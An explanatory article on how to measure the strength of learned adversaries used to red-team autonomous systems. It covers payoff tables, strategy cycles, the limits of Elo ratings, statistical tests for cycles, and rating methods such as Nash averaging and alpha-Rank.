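# Measuring the strength of learned adversaries when strategies form cycles

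## What it means for an adversary to be strong

A learned adversary is an opponent produced by training or automated search instead of by hand. Evaluators use such opponents to test autonomous systems, such as software that defends a computer network, flies a simulated fighter or plays a board game. They run many simulated contests between the system and the adversary and count how often the system fails. That count depends on the adversary as much as on the system. A network defender that stops nine attacks in ten may be excellent, or it may have met a poor attacker. Any claim about the system therefore requires a claim about the adversary's strength, which is hard to state because competitive games often have no single ranking from weakest to strongest. An attacker that defeats most defenders may rarely beat the one under test, while another that loses to nearly every other defender may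 beat that one almost every time.

The practice is a branch of red teaming, in which one group plays the enemy of another to expose its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War exercises for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. Blue is now the usual name for the defender and Red for the attacker that tests it.

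Human red teams are slow and expensive because skilled people must plan and carry out every attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives this as the main reason for automating red teaming. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's trained red-teaming agent found more working attacks on language models than human red-teamers did.

Official US policy already demands roughly this kind of test for weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It does not cover cyber capabilities. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.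 The 2023 version does not specify how capable the test adversary must be or how to demonstrate that capability.

### A red team made of software

The target is the system under test. It follows a policy, which is a complete rule, possibly randomised, that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. For example, a network defender observes alerts and the state of its machines. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) describes the defender's possible actions in the cyber simulator CybORG, which include restoring a host, isolating part of the network and planting decoys.

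Before the measurement, the evaluator freezes the target so that it stops learning and uses the same policy in every test episode. Freezing also makes an attacker easier to find. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that once one side's policy is fixed, the other side faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The target is now part of the environment, so the evaluator can train the attacker with standard reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The Red policy plays an episode in the simulator and collects a reward if it gets through. The learning algorithm then makes the choices that led to success more likely. This repeats, often millions of times. At the end, the evaluator freezes Red too and runs a new batch of episodes to estimate how often it succeeds.

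Many simulated red teams fall short of this standard. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) explains that CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used cyber-defence benchmark built on CybORG, sets its defenders against a single scripted attacker. Even learned opponents do not always learn against the target. In the simulated F-16 combat of *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), the opponents finished training beforehand and stayed fixed while the tested agents trained and fought, so the opponents could not adapt to the agents.

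### Three defenders and four attackers

In a small invented example, Blue has three candidate defenders, B1 to B3, and Red has four attack policies, R1 to R4. Each entry in the payoff table is the probability that Red gets through.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Red's average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

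The game is zero-sum, meaning Blue loses whatever Red gains, so one number per pairing gives the result for both sides. Red's goal is to maximize this number, and Blue's is to minimize it.

Suppose the target is B1 and the evaluator has only R1. B1 stops R1 90% of the time and looks safe. R1 is no weaker overall than R2 or R3. It gets past B2 90% of the time, and its average success rate of (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5 equals theirs, but it is badly matched to B1. A more careful evaluator might assemble all four attackers and pick the one with the highest average, which is R4 at 0.6. B1 stops only 40% of R4's attacks. This test is much better, but it still misses the main problem, which is that R3, despite its lower average, gets past B1 90% of the time.

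### Best responses, cycles and equilibria

Among these four policies, R3 is the best response to B1. A best response is a policy that does as well as any policy can against one fixed opponent. The table describes only an empirical game, a reduced game that includes only the listed strategies, so another attacker that nobody has trained might get past B1 every time. In a game of realistic size, training yields an approximate best response, the best attacker that a limited search could find.

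The best responses in the table form a cycle. Red's best response to B1 is R3, and Blue's best response to R3 is B3. Red's best response to B3 is R2, and Blue's best response to R2 is B2. Red's best response to B2 is R1, and Blue's best response to R1 is B1.

This is a cycle, the pattern familiar from rock-paper-scissors. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, define a game as transitive if, whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. Most real games, they note, mix transitive and cyclic parts, and they describe a picture from earlier research in which games have the shape of a spinning top, with many cycles among players of middling skill, few among the weakest and fewer still among the strongest. Training conditions matter too. The tables of results between trained Pokémon agents in *VGC-Bench* (2025) became more transitive as the agents trained with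 a larger set of teams. (Sampling noise can imitate a cycle, so an evaluator has to test for one.)

Cycles give each side a reason to be unpredictable. With R4 set aside for now, suppose Blue always uses the same defender. If Red knows which one, it can choose an attacker that gets through 90% of the time. If Blue instead picks one of its three defenders at random with equal probability, R1, R2 and R3 each succeed half the time. Red can guarantee the same success rate by picking among R1, R2 and R3 with equal probability. Neither side can then do better by changing its strategy, so this pair of random choices is an equilibrium mixture, or Nash equilibrium.

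The game value is the result when both sides play optimally, which here is 0.5. A finite zero-sum game has only one such value, because the highest result Red can guarantee itself, whatever Blue does, equals the lowest result Blue can hold Red to, whatever Red does.

With R4 back in the table, the value rises to 0.6. R4 succeeds 60% of the time against every defender, so no mixture of defenders can hold Red below that, and the equal mixture holds Red to exactly that. Red's equilibrium strategy is now R4 alone, so R4 is the attacker to send against a Blue side that plays optimally, whether attackers are chosen by average or by equilibrium. But if Blue always plays B1, Red does better with R3, the best response, which succeeds 90% of the time. B1's exploitability is the difference between that 0.9 and the game value of 0.6, which is 0.3 within this table. Exploitability is far harder to compute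 in large games.

### The Elo scale

The most familiar single figure for strength is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess and which, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes, people now also use to rank language models. If two players have ratings r and s, the predicted probability that the first beats the second is

1 / (1 + 10^((s − r)/400)).

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings. Equal ratings predict an even game, a lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a 400-point favourite should win ten games for every one it loses, or about 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, commonly 16 or 32, times the difference between the actual and predicted results, so an upset shifts ratings more than an expected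 win does.

A rating system that gives each player one number, such as Elo, cannot represent a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) observe in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance for paper against rock. They also give a real example from Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings.

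The same thing happens in the invented table. Balduzzi and colleagues show that fitted ratings make each player's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. B1, B2, B3, R1, R2 and R3 therefore get the same rating, and R4 is rated about 70 points higher. Under those ratings, R3 should get past B1 half the time, but the true figure is 0.9. Predicting 0.9 would require rating R3 roughly 380 points above B1, and no single rating for R3 can do that and also predict its 0.1 against B3.

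### Three questions in one

An adversary's strength can mean at least three things: how well it does against opponents in general, how much it hurt a particular target, and how close it came to the worst that any adversary could do to that target. These measures give different results for R4 against B1. R4 is the best of the four adversaries in general, and it gets through B1 60% of the time, which is two-thirds of R3's rate. R1 is average in general, and its rate against B1 is one-ninth of R3's.

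The best-known real example of an adversary that is weak in general but damaging to its target involves the Go program KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against it at settings where it plays better than any human. They win by luring KataGo into gross blunders, but they are poor Go players and lose to human amateurs. An evaluator who ranked candidate opponents by general playing strength would have discarded them at the start.

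Wang and colleagues were looking for this kind of cycle. If they had simply trained a better Go player than KataGo, we would have learned little from its wins about any particular weakness. Their result also makes the spinning-top picture less reassuring. Cycles may well be rare among highly skilled players, but an attacker does not have to be highly skilled.

Poker shows the opposite mismatch, where an opponent is excellent in general but does much less damage than it could. Timbers and colleagues took a policy very close to equilibrium in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, and played it against an agent trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. The near-equilibrium policy won, but by only about 30% as much as a best response would have. An exact calculation showed that the A2C agent was slightly easier to exploit than a player choosing moves at random, which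 the margin of its defeat did not reveal. An equilibrium policy is protected against every opponent, but it isn't tailored to exploit a bad one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who randomises equally only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

The right measure of strength depends on what the evaluator will use it for. General strength helps to predict results against a mixed population of opponents, provided that the opponents in the table resemble those the agent will face. This condition matters because, if the example had contained three identical copies of B2, R1's average would have risen to 0.66 and R1 would have ranked first, with no change in anyone's ability. Damage to the target is the simplest of the three measures, but it describes only one pairing and supports no conclusion about other attackers.

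Showing that the target is safe against a capable enemy requires knowing its worst-case performance, which is the hardest result to obtain. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, too many to compute an exact best response. A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on the target's exploitability, because a stronger one may exist.

Even an exactly known worst case doesn't show how hard a player is to beat. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are as exploitable as a chess player can be, although the first is clearly better. They suggest also recording how hard the winning line was to find, for instance by how much training the adversary needed. Wang and colleagues report that training their adversary against KataGo took less than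 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

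## Building the table of results and testing it for cycles

The evaluator first chooses which policies to include in the table. The Blue side should have the target and a few other defenders. The Red side should have every available attacker: scripted attackers, learned adversaries from separate training runs, and copies saved earlier in each run. A table with the target as the only defender can show which attacker hurts the target most, but a cycle can appear only if there are at least two defenders.

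The evaluator freezes every policy and runs each attacker against each defender for a fixed number of episodes with fresh random seeds. It records the number of successes and the number of episodes, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many episodes it is based on. In games such as chess, where a policy can play either side, each pair plays both ways round to cancel the advantage of moving first.

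If Red succeeds in a fraction p of n independent games, the standard error of that estimate (the typical size of its sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, 100 games give a standard error of 0.05, so an observed 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 60%. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,500 games per cell, or 30,000 games for the twelve cells of the table with three defenders and four attackers.

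### When one rating per player is enough

Once the table is filled in, the evaluator can check whether a single rating per player explains the results, which is easiest using log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for an even game, positive for a favourite and negative for an underdog. Under Elo, the log-odds that A beats B are proportional to A's rating minus B's. The log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must therefore sum to zero, because each rating is added once and subtracted once.

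Balduzzi and colleagues prove that some set of Elo ratings reproduces every win probability in a table if and only if the sum is zero around every triangle of players. They call this sum the curl, a term from vector calculus, where it measures rotation.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fails the test. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, 0.08 for B over C and −2.20 for C over A, which sum to −1.92. Elo ratings that fitted the first two results would predict that A beats C only 57% of the time. Yet the order is clear, with A above B and B above C. In a true cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, each log-odds would be 0.85 and the sum would be 2.54.

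| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of log-odds | Does Elo fit? | Is there a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.00 | Yes | No |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.10 | −1.92 | No | No |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.54 | No | Yes |

A cycle always fails the curl test, because its three log-odds have the same sign and cannot cancel. An ordered triple can fail it too, and the one in the second row has a much larger sum than the weak cycle in the third. The test detects only that the results are not additive, so to find a cycle, the evaluator has to look at who wins each pairing.

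Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when the game has no cycles. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability 0.55 each, while player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.95. Player 1 is favored against both opponents. But player 2 has more expected wins in total, 1.40 against 1.10, and Elo ratings fitted to a complete table follow those totals, so Elo ranks player 2 first.

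Non-additive results also make Elo's predictions depend on what else is in the table. When Lanctot and colleagues put ten copies of B into their example, Elo's predicted win rate for A over C was about 63%, while the true rate was 90%.

### Attackers against defenders

A table where attackers play only defenders has no triangles, because two attackers never meet. Balduzzi and colleagues handle a similar case, agents scored on a set of tasks, by treating agents and tasks as two kinds of player. Averages fully explain such a table if each score equals the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty.

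The same idea works for Red and Blue once the success rates are in log-odds. If one rating per player is enough, the gap between two attackers must be the same against every defender. An evaluator can check this on any two-by-two block by subtracting the attackers' gap against one defender from their gap against the other.

In the invented table, attacker R1 gets past defender B1 with probability 0.1 and attacker R3 does so with probability 0.9, so R1 trails R3 by 4.39 in log-odds. Against defender B2, the probabilities are 0.9 for R1 and 0.5 for R3, so R1 leads by 2.20. The difference between the two log-odds gaps is −4.39 − 2.20 = −6.59, which is very far from zero.

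Here too, a non-zero result can mean two things. If one attacker does better against both defenders but by different margins, the results are non-additive, but the attackers rank the same against both. In this block, each attacker does better against a different defender, so no single ranking of the attackers is right for both defenders. That reversal matters more to an evaluator than who wins more than half the time, because 0.5 is an arbitrary threshold in security, where an attacker that succeeds 20% of the time may be intolerable. In the invented table, the cycle of best responses happens to be a cycle of wins too, with each policy beating the next 90% of the time.

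### Telling a cycle from noise

Sampling error affects all these sums. The variance of an estimated log-odds is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)), so 100 games between equal players give a standard error of 0.2, and a sum over three such pairings has a standard error of about 0.35. With 100 games per pairing, the sum of −1.92 in the ordered example is more than four standard errors from zero, and the 2.54 of the strong cycle is more than six. The weak cycle's 0.60 is less than two, which chance could easily produce. (A cell with no wins or no losses has infinite log-odds. A common remedy is to add half a win and half a loss to each cell.)

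Noise creates false cycles most readily among players of similar strength. If three policies are exactly equal, one will still lead in each pairing by luck. Ignoring exact ties, there are eight equally likely patterns of leads, and two of them are cycles, so a quarter of all triples of equal players will look like rock-paper-scissors. Ten equal policies form 120 triples and should show about 30 false cycles. Playing more games shrinks the leads but doesn't remove these cycles. The evaluator has to require that every win rate in a suspected cycle differ from 0.5 by more than its sampling error, and preferably replay those pairings with new seeds, since searching many triples favors lucky results.

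*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training programs to play xiangqi, or Chinese chess, reports a cycle with one weakly supported edge. The cycle is among three agents that one training run produced in sequence. The win rates around it were 0.62, 0.54 and 0.63, from at least 100 games per pairing. (The text gives the wrong winner for the last pairing, evidently by mistake.) At 100 games, the three log-odds sum to 1.18, more than three standard errors from zero, so a single rating per agent probably doesn't fit. But 0.54 is less than one standard error from an even score, and if the true figure were 0.49, there would be no cycle. It would take about 625 games to put a win rate of 0.54 two standard errors above even.

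Formal tests combine the evidence from the whole table. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, work with results that have a margin, such as a score difference. They fit one score per player and add up the squared gaps between the observed and fitted margins, weighting each pair by its number of games. They then compare this total with totals from simulated data in which one score per player is enough. When they planted two overlapping cyclic triples in a simulated contest with 30 players and 10 games per pair, their test detected the misfit 82% of the time. The classical method of Kendall and Smith, which counts cyclic triples, detected it 8% of the time, barely above the rate of false alarms. Counting discards the margins, and real cycles are hard to distinguish from those that arise by chance. For plain wins and losses, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing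 for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the family of statistical models that includes Elo.

Two of Singh and Davidov's results affect how an evaluator should allocate a limited number of games. Their test has no power unless the pairs played include closed triangles, so a sparse schedule can make cycles undetectable however many games each pair plays. A Red-versus-Blue table needs complete two-by-two blocks instead. A test of the whole table can also miss a few cyclic players among many ordinary ones. Testing a small group separately can find them if the evaluator chose the group in advance.

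Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected the single-score model in all nine, with a p-value of 0.045 in the 2023–24 season and below 0.001 in the others. They describe this as evidence of cycles, but they call a triple cyclical whenever its sum differs from zero, which would include the ordered example of Lanctot and colleagues. They identified the teams involved by counting cycles in raw win fractions. Two teams meet only a few times a season, so some of the 12 teams they list for 2023–24 may be there by chance.

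### Splitting a table into two parts

A test for cycles gives a yes or no, but an evaluator may also want to know how much of the table a single rating per player misses. Balduzzi and colleagues measure this with the Hodge decomposition, which splits any table of log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against all players, counting itself as zero. The differences between those ratings form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole table, and each part's share is its fraction of that total.

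In the invented Red-versus-Blue table, the corresponding split puts about 99% of the variation in the cyclic part. Ratings capture only R4's small lead over the other attackers.

The name "cyclic part" is misleading, however, because this part can be large even when the players form no cycle. For the ordered example with win rates of 0.55, 0.52 and 0.90, the method gives A, B and C ratings of 0.80, −0.04 and −0.76. These ratings predict that A beats B 70% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. The leftovers form a cycle of 0.64 per edge and make up a quarter of the table's squared size. A large cyclic part means that a single rating per player fits the results badly, and the evaluator still has to check who beats whom to learn why.

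The disc game gives a more flexible description. Each player is a point (u, v) on a plane, and the log-odds that player i beats player j are

uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

A player beats everyone who lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, as seen from the origin. Three points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 0.99 reproduce the cycle with 0.7 on each edge. If all the points lie on one side of a line through the origin, no cycle can go around the origin, so the game is transitive. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a disc game is either fully transitive or has one cycle running through all its players.

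In the transitive case, each player has a strength u/v and a consistency v. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Together, the two numbers exactly fit the example that Elo could not fit. If A and C have a consistency of 1, B's is about 0.13, so B's games are close to even against anyone.

Any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if the largest of these components is transitive, even if smaller components are cyclic. Vadori and Savani showed that this method can also fail on a transitive game by constructing one that decomposes into exactly two components, both cyclic. They point out that who beats whom depends only on the signs of the log-odds, which the components need not preserve.

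Extra components can also fit noise. To check for this, Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the cells in each table and tested how well each model predicted them. The disc model predicted hidden results better than Elo on average across a collection of game tables. On tables of random numbers, models with more parameters did worse. An evaluator can run the same check. If cyclic structure doesn't help a model predict unseen results, it gives little reason to believe in a cycle.

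### Nash clustering

A third method, Nash clustering, sorts policies into groups without ratings. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for games in which both players choose from the same set of policies. The evaluator computes an equilibrium mixture over all the policies and puts those with nonzero probability into the first cluster. The evaluator then removes them and solves the game again with the remaining policies to get the next cluster, repeating this until none are left. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly, which makes the result unique.

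The order of the clusters measures strength, and a cluster's size measures how cyclic the game is at that level. Rock, paper and scissors form one cluster of three. In the ordered example, A beats B and C, so it forms the first cluster alone. B forms the second and C the third, so the method correctly finds no cycle. An optimal mixture of the strategies in an earlier cluster at least breaks even against a later cluster, although individual members may lose.

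The method doesn't apply directly to attackers and defenders, because they choose from different sets of strategies. One solution is for each entrant to supply both an attacker and a defender, and to play both roles against each opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues do the same for board games by having each player move first once.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues developed Nash clustering to test the idea that the games people like to play are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. Such games reward practice, so better players should generally beat worse ones. They also allow different styles, and at middling skill one style can counter another. The top should be narrower at both ends, because style should matter less among the best players and there should be few ways to lose to everybody.

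Their main theorem concerns the wide middle. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. In any such game, every possible pattern of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ policies (rounded down) occurs among some set of policies. The proof constructs policies that first encode their own identities in their moves, then decode the opponent's identity, look up the assigned result, and play to produce it. In Go, the players can encode about 1,000 bits in the order in which they fill their own halves of the board, after which the designated loser resigns. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 policies, and rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits.

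These policies cooperate to fix the result, and nobody trying to win would play them. The theorem proves that enormous cycles exist, but not that competent players encounter them or that cycles become rarer towards the highest skill levels. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the overall shape unproved, and they used experiments to investigate that shape.

The study covered nine games: Hex on a 3×3 board, Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, and the video game StarCraft II. Standard search programs generated 2,000 policies for each of the eight board games. The programs searched to different depths so that the policies would differ in skill, and some searched for ways to lose. Removing duplicates left an average of about 1,000 policies per game. Fixed random seeds made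 every policy deterministic, so each pair needed only two games, with the policies switching sides, to give a result free of sampling error.

In all nine games, the clusters were largest among strategies of middling strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest. Some cycling remained among the strongest strategies, even in 3×3 Go. In two other games from the game-theory literature, the clusters kept growing as play improved. These were Blotto, where players divide troops among several battlefields, and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. This exception matters for testing cyber defenders and combat agents, because those contests often involve hidden information and simultaneous choices, which makes them more like poker and Blotto than like Go.

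The choice of policies also limits the finding. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct deterministic policies, and the experiment sampled only about a thousand of them. The narrow bottom of the spinning top is partly due to the programs built to lose. The StarCraft II table came from 900 agents produced in training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. Later agents had trained to beat earlier ones, so the earliest lost to nearly everyone even though they weren't built to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues say that this table reflects the geometry of AlphaStar's training and not necessarily that of StarCraft II.

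A spinning-top shape may reflect where the evaluator's policies are concentrated as much as it reflects the game. In a simulation in the paper's appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues gave each player a random strength from a bell curve and added an independent random number to each pairing. The results also formed a spinning top, because most players had middling strength and crowded groups have more opportunities to form cycles. In another simulation, they added noise to cycle-free tables generated from Elo ratings, and the Nash clusters grew substantially.

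### Evidence from human players

Using human games avoids the artificial choice of policies but creates other difficulties. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected over a billion games from two online chess sites. They sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess, the larger site. They grouped players into bands by rating and treated each band as one policy. Both the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, in every year they studied and on both sites. Li and colleagues used much the same procedure on just over 10,000 human xiangqi games, fewer than one month of the chess sample, and also found the most cycling at middle ratings.

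The consistency across years and sites is encouraging, but the procedure is biased toward the expected result. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the cell with Elo's prediction, and Elo's predictions can't contain cycles. Empty cells are most likely at the very top and bottom, where players are scarce and the hypothesis predicts few cycles. A rating band also averages over many people with different styles rather than representing a single policy, so it can hide real cycles between individuals. Neighbouring bands are so evenly matched that small errors can create false cycles.

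Bertrand and colleagues kept individual players separate. They used 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft games, and varied how many times a pair had to meet for its result to count. With more than 80 meetings per pair, the main component of the chess results was fully transitive. StarCraft remained less transitive than chess even with more than 200 meetings per pair. Raising the threshold removes noise, but it also changes the sample, since people who play each other 80 times are an unusual group. For strong chess players, the result fits the narrow upper part of the spinning top, and the researchers obtained it without filling in missing cells.

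## Ranking adversaries when the results contain cycles

An evaluator who has dozens of attackers but time to run only a few in the final test has to rank them, usually by average success rate or Elo rating. In the invented table, both measures put R4 first, and Elo puts it ahead by about 70 points. Elo correctly predicts that R4 succeeds 60% of the time against every defender, but it predicts a 50% success rate for R3 against B1, when the true rate is 90%. An evaluator who kept only the top-rated attacker would never run R3, the attack that B1 handles worst.

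### Why ratings depend on the schedule

When results contain cycles, the ratings also depend on who played whom. Suppose R1 and R3 play only against B1. R1 gets through 10% of the time and R3 90%, so R3's Elo rating is 763 points higher. If the same two policies play only against B2, R1's rating is 382 points higher. If they play all three defenders equally often, their ratings are equal.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that ratings can depend on the schedule of games whenever results fail the curl test. They define a schedule by the probability that each pair of players will play next. As long as chains of games link all the players, each schedule leads to exactly one set of ratings that further games leave unchanged on average. That set is the same for every schedule if and only if the results pass the curl test.

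The proof uses schedules so sparse that only one chain of games links any two players. Elo then sets the rating gap between two players to the sum of the log-odds along their chain. If the results fail the curl test, two chains between the same players can give different sums. This can happen even when the results contain no cycle. In the earlier ordered example, where A beats C 90% of the time, Elo puts A 382 points above C if they play each other, but 49 points above if B is their only link.

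Many platforms worsen the problem by pairing players with similar ratings, which makes the ratings and the schedule depend on each other. Hamilton and colleagues use their result to explain an earlier finding that such ratings may never settle.

Near-copies of a policy have the same effect as a lopsided schedule, because they add games against what is effectively one opponent. A table of learned adversaries usually contains many near-copies, since versions saved late in one training run tend to play alike. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Each agent's average log-odds of winning is zero. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's average to −1.15 and raises B's to 1.15, so B now looks like the best agent.

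### Multidimensional Elo

One remedy keeps the Elo rating and adds some numbers that describe a player's style. In the simplest version of multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, each player i has a rating rᵢ and a point (uᵢ, vᵢ) on a plane. With ratings in log-odds units, the log-odds that player i beats player j are

rᵢ − rⱼ + uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

The last two terms are a disc game. Fitting uses the same win-loss record as Elo and adjusts the ratings and points together until the predictions match the results as closely as possible. More complicated cycles may need more than one point per player.

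This simplest version reproduces all twelve entries of the invented table. R4 is at the centre of the plane and keeps its 70-point lead. The other six policies are evenly spaced around a circle in the order B1, R1, B2, R2, B3, R3, and each beats the next 90% of the time. Policies on opposite sides, such as B1 and R2, are evenly matched.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on results from eight Go programs, including the AlphaGo versions and Zen. For the three programs that form a cycle, it predicted win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%. Each prediction was within five percentage points of the true rate, and the predicted favourite was correct in every pairing.

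Multidimensional Elo predicts pairings better, but it doesn't solve the ranking problem, because sorting the attackers by the rating part alone still puts R4 first and leaves the other three tied. Lanctot and colleagues point out that adding copies of agents can still distort the results. The method is most useful for predicting pairings that nobody has run. If the table is complete, the evaluator can look up how R3 did against B1.

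### Nash averaging

Nash averaging changes how much each opponent counts. An ordinary average counts every opponent once. Balduzzi and colleagues instead treat the payoff table as a game in which one player chooses an attacker and the other chooses a defender. They compute the equilibrium mixture for each side, taking the most even mixture if there are several. Each policy's score is its expected result against the other side's mixture. (When all the agents can play one another, both players choose from the same list, and the payoffs are log-odds.)

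In the equilibrium of the invented table, Red plays only R4, Blue mixes its three defenders equally, and the game value is 0.6. R4 therefore scores 0.6 against this mix, the other attackers score 0.5, and the defenders tie. R3 has zero weight but is still the hardest test for B1, because the equilibrium assumes that Blue can vary its defender and a frozen target cannot.

The main advantage of Nash averaging is that adding copies of an agent does not distort the results. In the three-agent cycle, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third. Adding a second copy of C splits C's third between the two copies and leaves all the scores at zero. In the invented table, adding two extra copies of B2 puts R1 first on plain averages but does not change Red's equilibrium strategy or the game value.

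Copies can still affect the other attackers' scores when the equilibrium isn't unique. Blue has many equilibrium mixtures here, because every defender does equally badly against R4. With the extra copies of B2, the most even of these mixtures puts more total weight on B2, which raises R1's score from 0.5 to 0.6, level with R4's.

Small errors in the table can also cause large changes in the weights. If R4 got through 51% of the time instead of 60%, it would still have all of Red's weight. At 49% it would have none, and R1, R2 and R3 would have a third each. With a hundred games against each defender, R4's overall success rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 51% from 49%. The game value would change much less, from 0.51 to 0.50. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture that is optimal for a slightly wrong table is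 nearly optimal for the true one, even if the true equilibrium is quite different.

Nash averaging can also base an agent's score on only a handful of opponents or tasks, even when plenty of other data exist. Lanctot and colleagues object to this, and add that the result can be highly sensitive to which agents are in the table. But the method does expose tests that are too easy. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, one of them a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first with the best programs, and the researchers concluded that the programs had appeared superhuman because the set of games suited them.

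### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (2019) replaces the equilibrium with a process in which the sides keep adapting to each other. It starts from a response graph. For a Red-versus-Blue table, each point of the graph pairs one attacker with one defender. An arrow leads from one pairing to another if one side does better by making that change in its policy while the other side keeps its own.

The method then sends a random walk through the graph. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, give the probability of each switch. If a switch would change the switching side's payoff by Δ, its probability is

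η (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ)),

where η is one divided by the number of possible switches, m is a population size taken from evolutionary models, and α controls how strongly the walk favours improvements. If Δ is zero, the probability is η/m. At high α, the walk takes improving switches with probability η and almost never takes harmful ones. The output is the walk's stationary distribution, which is the share of time it spends at each pairing in the long run.

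The invented table has twelve pairings. Blue has two possible switches from each pairing and Red has three, so η is 1/5. When B1 faces R4, Red gains only by switching to R3. Blue then gains by switching to B2 or B3, Red responds, and the walk never settles. In the limit of high α, the walk spends a third of its time at pairings with R4 and two-ninths at pairings with each of the other attackers.

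R4 still ranks first, but with far less weight than under Nash averaging, which gives it all the weight. R4 is the safest choice against an unpredictable Blue side, but once Blue has settled on one defender, Red always has a better attacker. The stationary distribution also ranks individual pairings. Six pairings, including B1 against R3, tie for first with one-ninth of the time each, so this ranking keeps some information that the ranking of attackers loses.

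α-Rank works for games with more than two players and games that aren't zero-sum, where equilibria are hard to compute. *OpenSpiel* (2019), an open-source library of games and algorithms, includes a version for several populations, which is what a Red-versus-Blue table requires. The chain grows quickly, however. As *α^α-Rank* (2019) explains, it has a state for every combination of policies, so 100 attackers and 100 defenders make 10,000 states.

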